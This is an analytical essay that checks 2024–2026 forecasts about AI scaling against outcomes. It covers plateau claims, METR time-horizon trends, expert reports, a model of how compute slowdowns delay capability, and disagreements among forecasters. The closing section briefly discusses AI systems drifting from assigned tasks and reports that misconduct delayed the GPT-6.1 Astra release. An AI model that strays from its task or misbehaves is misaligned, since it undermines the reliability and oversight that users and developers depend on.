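Lenders and developers commit money to compute years before they know what results it will produce, so they rely on forecasts. Several prominent forecasts about scaling are now old enough to check against what happened.

### The plateau claims of late 2024

In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the best-known advocates of scaling, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had levelled off. "Scaling the right thing matters more now than ever," he said. The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next model, improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in The Obsolete Newsletter that Sutskever's new company had much less money than its rivals and would benefit if people believed him.

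Staff at Google and Anthropic had similar complaints, according to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Google's next Gemini model was improving more slowly than expected, and Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus. OpenAI's Orion had matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through its training but ended up only modestly better. OpenAI employees said training on synthetic data had made the model too similar to earlier ones.

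Orion's slow improvement late in training is less surprising than it sounds. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, training a model of fixed size on four times as much text reduces the data term in the loss by only about 40% and leaves the model-size term unchanged. A model that matches its predecessor a quarter of the way through training should therefore improve only modestly after that, even if the scaling law holds.

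Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, denied that progress had reached a plateau, saying "There is no wall". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, saw no evidence that progress was levelling off, though he added that it could stop at any time. Both were raising money from investors who expected progress to continue.

The narrower claims were the most accurate. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it disappointed many users. Developers also moved much of their effort to RL and inference, as the press had reported they would. But overall progress sped up, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, whereas Lovely had expected capabilities to keep improving at a slower pace. Investment also kept growing, though he had warned that it might collapse if deep learning had hit a wall.

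It is harder to judge whether pretraining itself had levelled off, because later models combine it with other methods. In November 2026 OpenAI published perplexity figures for its pretrained models, and Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #196* that the figures improved over time. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 1.97 gives a perplexity of about 7.2. At that level, the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about seven equally likely tokens.

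Falling perplexity is evidence against a complete halt in pretraining. But better data and model designs also lower perplexity, so the figures show the return to compute only if we also know how much compute each model used. OpenAI proposed perplexity as a measure developers could use to pace their progress, and asked other companies to publish their figures.

### Forecasts that were too low or too high

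Simple extrapolation has also underestimated progress. Extending METR's seven-month doubling time from o1's 50% horizon of 41 minutes in December 2024 gives about 3 hours 20 minutes by April 2026. The best model reached about 17 hours, five times as long. METR changed its tasks in the meantime, but that explains little of the gap.

In December 2025, David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia predicted in *AI in 2026* that 2026 would be a "Year of Delays" for both data centres and artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

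He was partly right about data centres, since some on-site power projects ran late, but the largest sites kept growing quickly. His prediction about AGI is harder to grade because people disagree about what would count, though measured capabilities showed no sign of a delay.

### What expert reports said in 2026

Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years, published its third report on 10 November 2026. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists twelve takeaways from the report. The first is that scaling produced the main advances in generative AI of the past five years but is now running into limits on data and compute. According to the panel, these limits are moving the frontier towards reasoning and inference-time compute.

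In *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, Constantin (2026) reports that the study's panel believes scaling is nearing its limits because new, high-quality data are running short and compute for frontier models costs too much. The panel expects developers to rely more on better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning.

The headline of Constantin's article makes a stronger claim than the report's conclusions. The last takeaway is that if the current pace continues, the next five years should be as surprising as the last five. Longer reasoning also uses compute, so the panel is partly describing a change in where developers use it. Because the takeaways give no date or probability for the limits, it will be hard to tell later whether the panel was right.

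Sara Hooker, who wrote *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, was one of the panel's 12 members. The report's prediction of smaller models and smarter algorithms is close to her argument in that paper, so the two shouldn't count as fully independent evidence.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that benchmark scores in language, reasoning, coding and mathematics rose during 2025, faster than researchers could replace the tests. Its first takeaway, as Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes it, is "Capability is accelerating — not plateauing". This need not contradict AI100's claim, which is about how developers achieve such results. Both would be right if developers were making fast progress mainly through RL and longer reasoning.

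The AI100 panel also wrote that "AI is not yet paying its way", because it found no clear effect in national economic statistics or in companies' returns. AI developers' revenue has nevertheless grown quickly, which is possible because customers can spend heavily on AI before they profit from it. If those profits don't come, the revenue that pays for larger training runs may not last.

Many investors and founders share this worry. In a quick poll at an industry summit in November 2026, 80% of respondents thought AI was in a bubble that would probably deflate "next year or later", according to Newcomer, the publication that ran the event. Almost all respondents were also optimistic about Anthropic's planned public offering.

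The poll is weak evidence about scaling. A bubble can burst because investors paid too much for companies whose models keep improving, and "next year or later" covers almost any date. Many respondents also had money at stake because they fund or run AI companies, and Oracle, which rents out computing capacity, was one of the sponsors.

### How slower compute growth would delay capability

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how much a given slowdown in compute would affect AI capability, which none of the judgements above covers. The model measures capability using the time horizon metric from METR, where Becker works.

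They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute (training compute times algorithmic efficiency). Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute, and each new improvement may be harder to find than the last. If training and experiments keep the same shares of a developer's research compute, then

horizon growth = ε × (1 + g) × compute growth

Here ε is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more training compute with the algorithms unchanged, and g is the percentage improvement in algorithms that eventually follows from 1% more experimental compute. Growth is measured on a log scale, so a fall from fourfold to twofold a year counts as a halving. In OpenAI's record since 2018, horizons and research compute had grown at nearly the same rate, so the product of the two factors is about 1.

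If compute growth halves, horizon growth therefore halves too. Suppose compute and horizons have both been growing fourfold a year and slow to twofold. Horizons then double every year instead of every six months. The delay before an agent can complete tasks that take a person a working month (about 160 hours) depends on how long a task the agent can already complete.

| Success rate | Horizon when compute slows | Doublings still needed | Wait without slowdown | Wait with slowdown | Delay |
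|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 4 | 2 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| 80% | 2.5 hours | 6 | 3 years | 6 years | 3 years |

The 80% horizon suffers a longer delay because more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown begins.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending plans to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. Under those plans, compute grows at roughly its old rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. The forecast puts a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, instead of the 2029 implied by the old trend. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. The team describes this scenario as mainly illustrative.

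They tested one part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose models differ in size but hardly in training methods. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores but measured Llama's directly, using a less careful version of METR's procedure. After they corrected for Llama's fixed amount of training text, a single value of ε explained 95% of the variation within families.

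That value was 0.454, which means that the horizon doubles with about 4.6 times the training compute. If errors per step fell only as fast as reducible loss, doubling the horizon would take 49 to 90 times the compute.

The model assumes a seven-month doubling time, which is out of date. Globaia's chart of METR's data gives 129 days since 2023. For compute alone to explain that speed-up, research compute would have had to grow about sevenfold a year instead of a little over threefold. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total capacity grew about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025, so something else, such as RL or help from AI in research, has probably contributed.

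At the faster pace, the best AI model would go from 17 hours to a working month by mid-2027, earlier than even the forecast that assumes no slowdown. The forecast dates are therefore too late, but the proposed mechanism could still be right, because the slowdown it describes hasn't begun yet.

### Where forecasters disagree

Forecasters who agree that compute will grow more slowly can still expect very different delays, because they disagree about returns per unit of compute. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which each further increase in compute lengthens the horizon by a smaller percentage. This version fitted the Llama and Qwen data slightly better and raised the delay for a one-week horizon from two years to seven. The extra five years depend on a slight curve in data from two model families, both much smaller than today's frontier models.

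Experts also disagree about the **supply of compute**, and much of that disagreement is about who will pay. In 2024 Amodei thought the cost of a training run could rise from as much as $100 million to $100 billion within a few years. That October Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, asked whether anyone would really train models costing hundreds of billions of dollars. He thought the scaling paradigm would break down at some point, and saw longer reasoning as a way around the problem.

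Most supply forecasts focus on power, chips and money, but public opposition could also matter. Constantin reports that American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in the November 2026 elections. The Nasdaq 100 lost about $1.8 trillion after the votes, according to a headline in Linford's (2026) newsletter, *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, but the timing alone can't show that the votes caused the fall. If local opposition spreads, developers may have to build in less convenient places or abroad, which would make each site slower and more expensive to complete.

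**Reliability on long tasks** determines which milestone a forecaster should care about. In the Whitfill model, customers who want to leave an agent unsupervised must wait longer than those who can check its work and accept a 50% success rate. The two groups can therefore disagree about whether scaling is still worthwhile even if they accept the same forecast. Mowshowitz drew a similar distinction in *AI #197* in December 2026, finding OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessor but worse in many ways that affected its usefulness. He kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes. This is one user's opinion, but benchmarks could easily miss such a difference.

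The largest disagreement is about whether AI speeds up AI research. The Whitfill team leaves this effect out of its main forecast because it assumes that experimental compute, not the number of researchers, limits algorithmic progress. When the team adds human researchers to the model in an appendix, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The change is small because OpenAI's staff had grown only 1.6-fold a year.

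AI assistance could change that result considerably. Suppose it makes the effective research workforce grow fourfold a year, and compute had been growing 3.3-fold a year before its growth halved. With the appendix's constants, horizon growth would be only about 10% lower than before the slowdown. This calculation assumes that extra researchers can partly make up for scarce compute. If every new idea needs a large experiment, they can't, and the main forecast is more accurate.

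METR's visit to Anthropic is the best available evidence on this question, though METR was very unsure how much of the company's speed-up came from AI assistance. Success in other sciences is less informative. Linford reports that a research system using an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing, but much AI research requires training a large model to find out whether an idea works, which a mathematical proof does not.

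### Drift is missing from the forecasts

None of these forecasts includes drift as an explicit variable. The Whitfill model accounts for reliability only through the choice between a 50% and an 80% success rate, so it does not model whether larger systems are more or less likely to stray from a task.

If drift grew with scale, the 80% horizon would probably grow more slowly than the 50% horizon. For example, if the 80% horizon started at a quarter of the 50% horizon and doubled every nine months while the 50% horizon doubled every six, it would be a sixteenth of the 50% horizon after three years. AISI's analysis found no such divergence in METR's data.

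The version of the model with falling returns could capture some of the effect of drift, but it couldn't show that drift was the cause. The curve might also bend because good training data is scarce or because tasks get harder faster than they get longer.

Misconduct could also delay releases, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra. The Whitfill model assumes that new compute improves released models immediately, though the paper acknowledges that there must be some lag. A constant lag of three months would make every forecast date three months later without changing the rate of progress. Released models would improve more slowly only if each generation took longer than the last to make safe enough to release.
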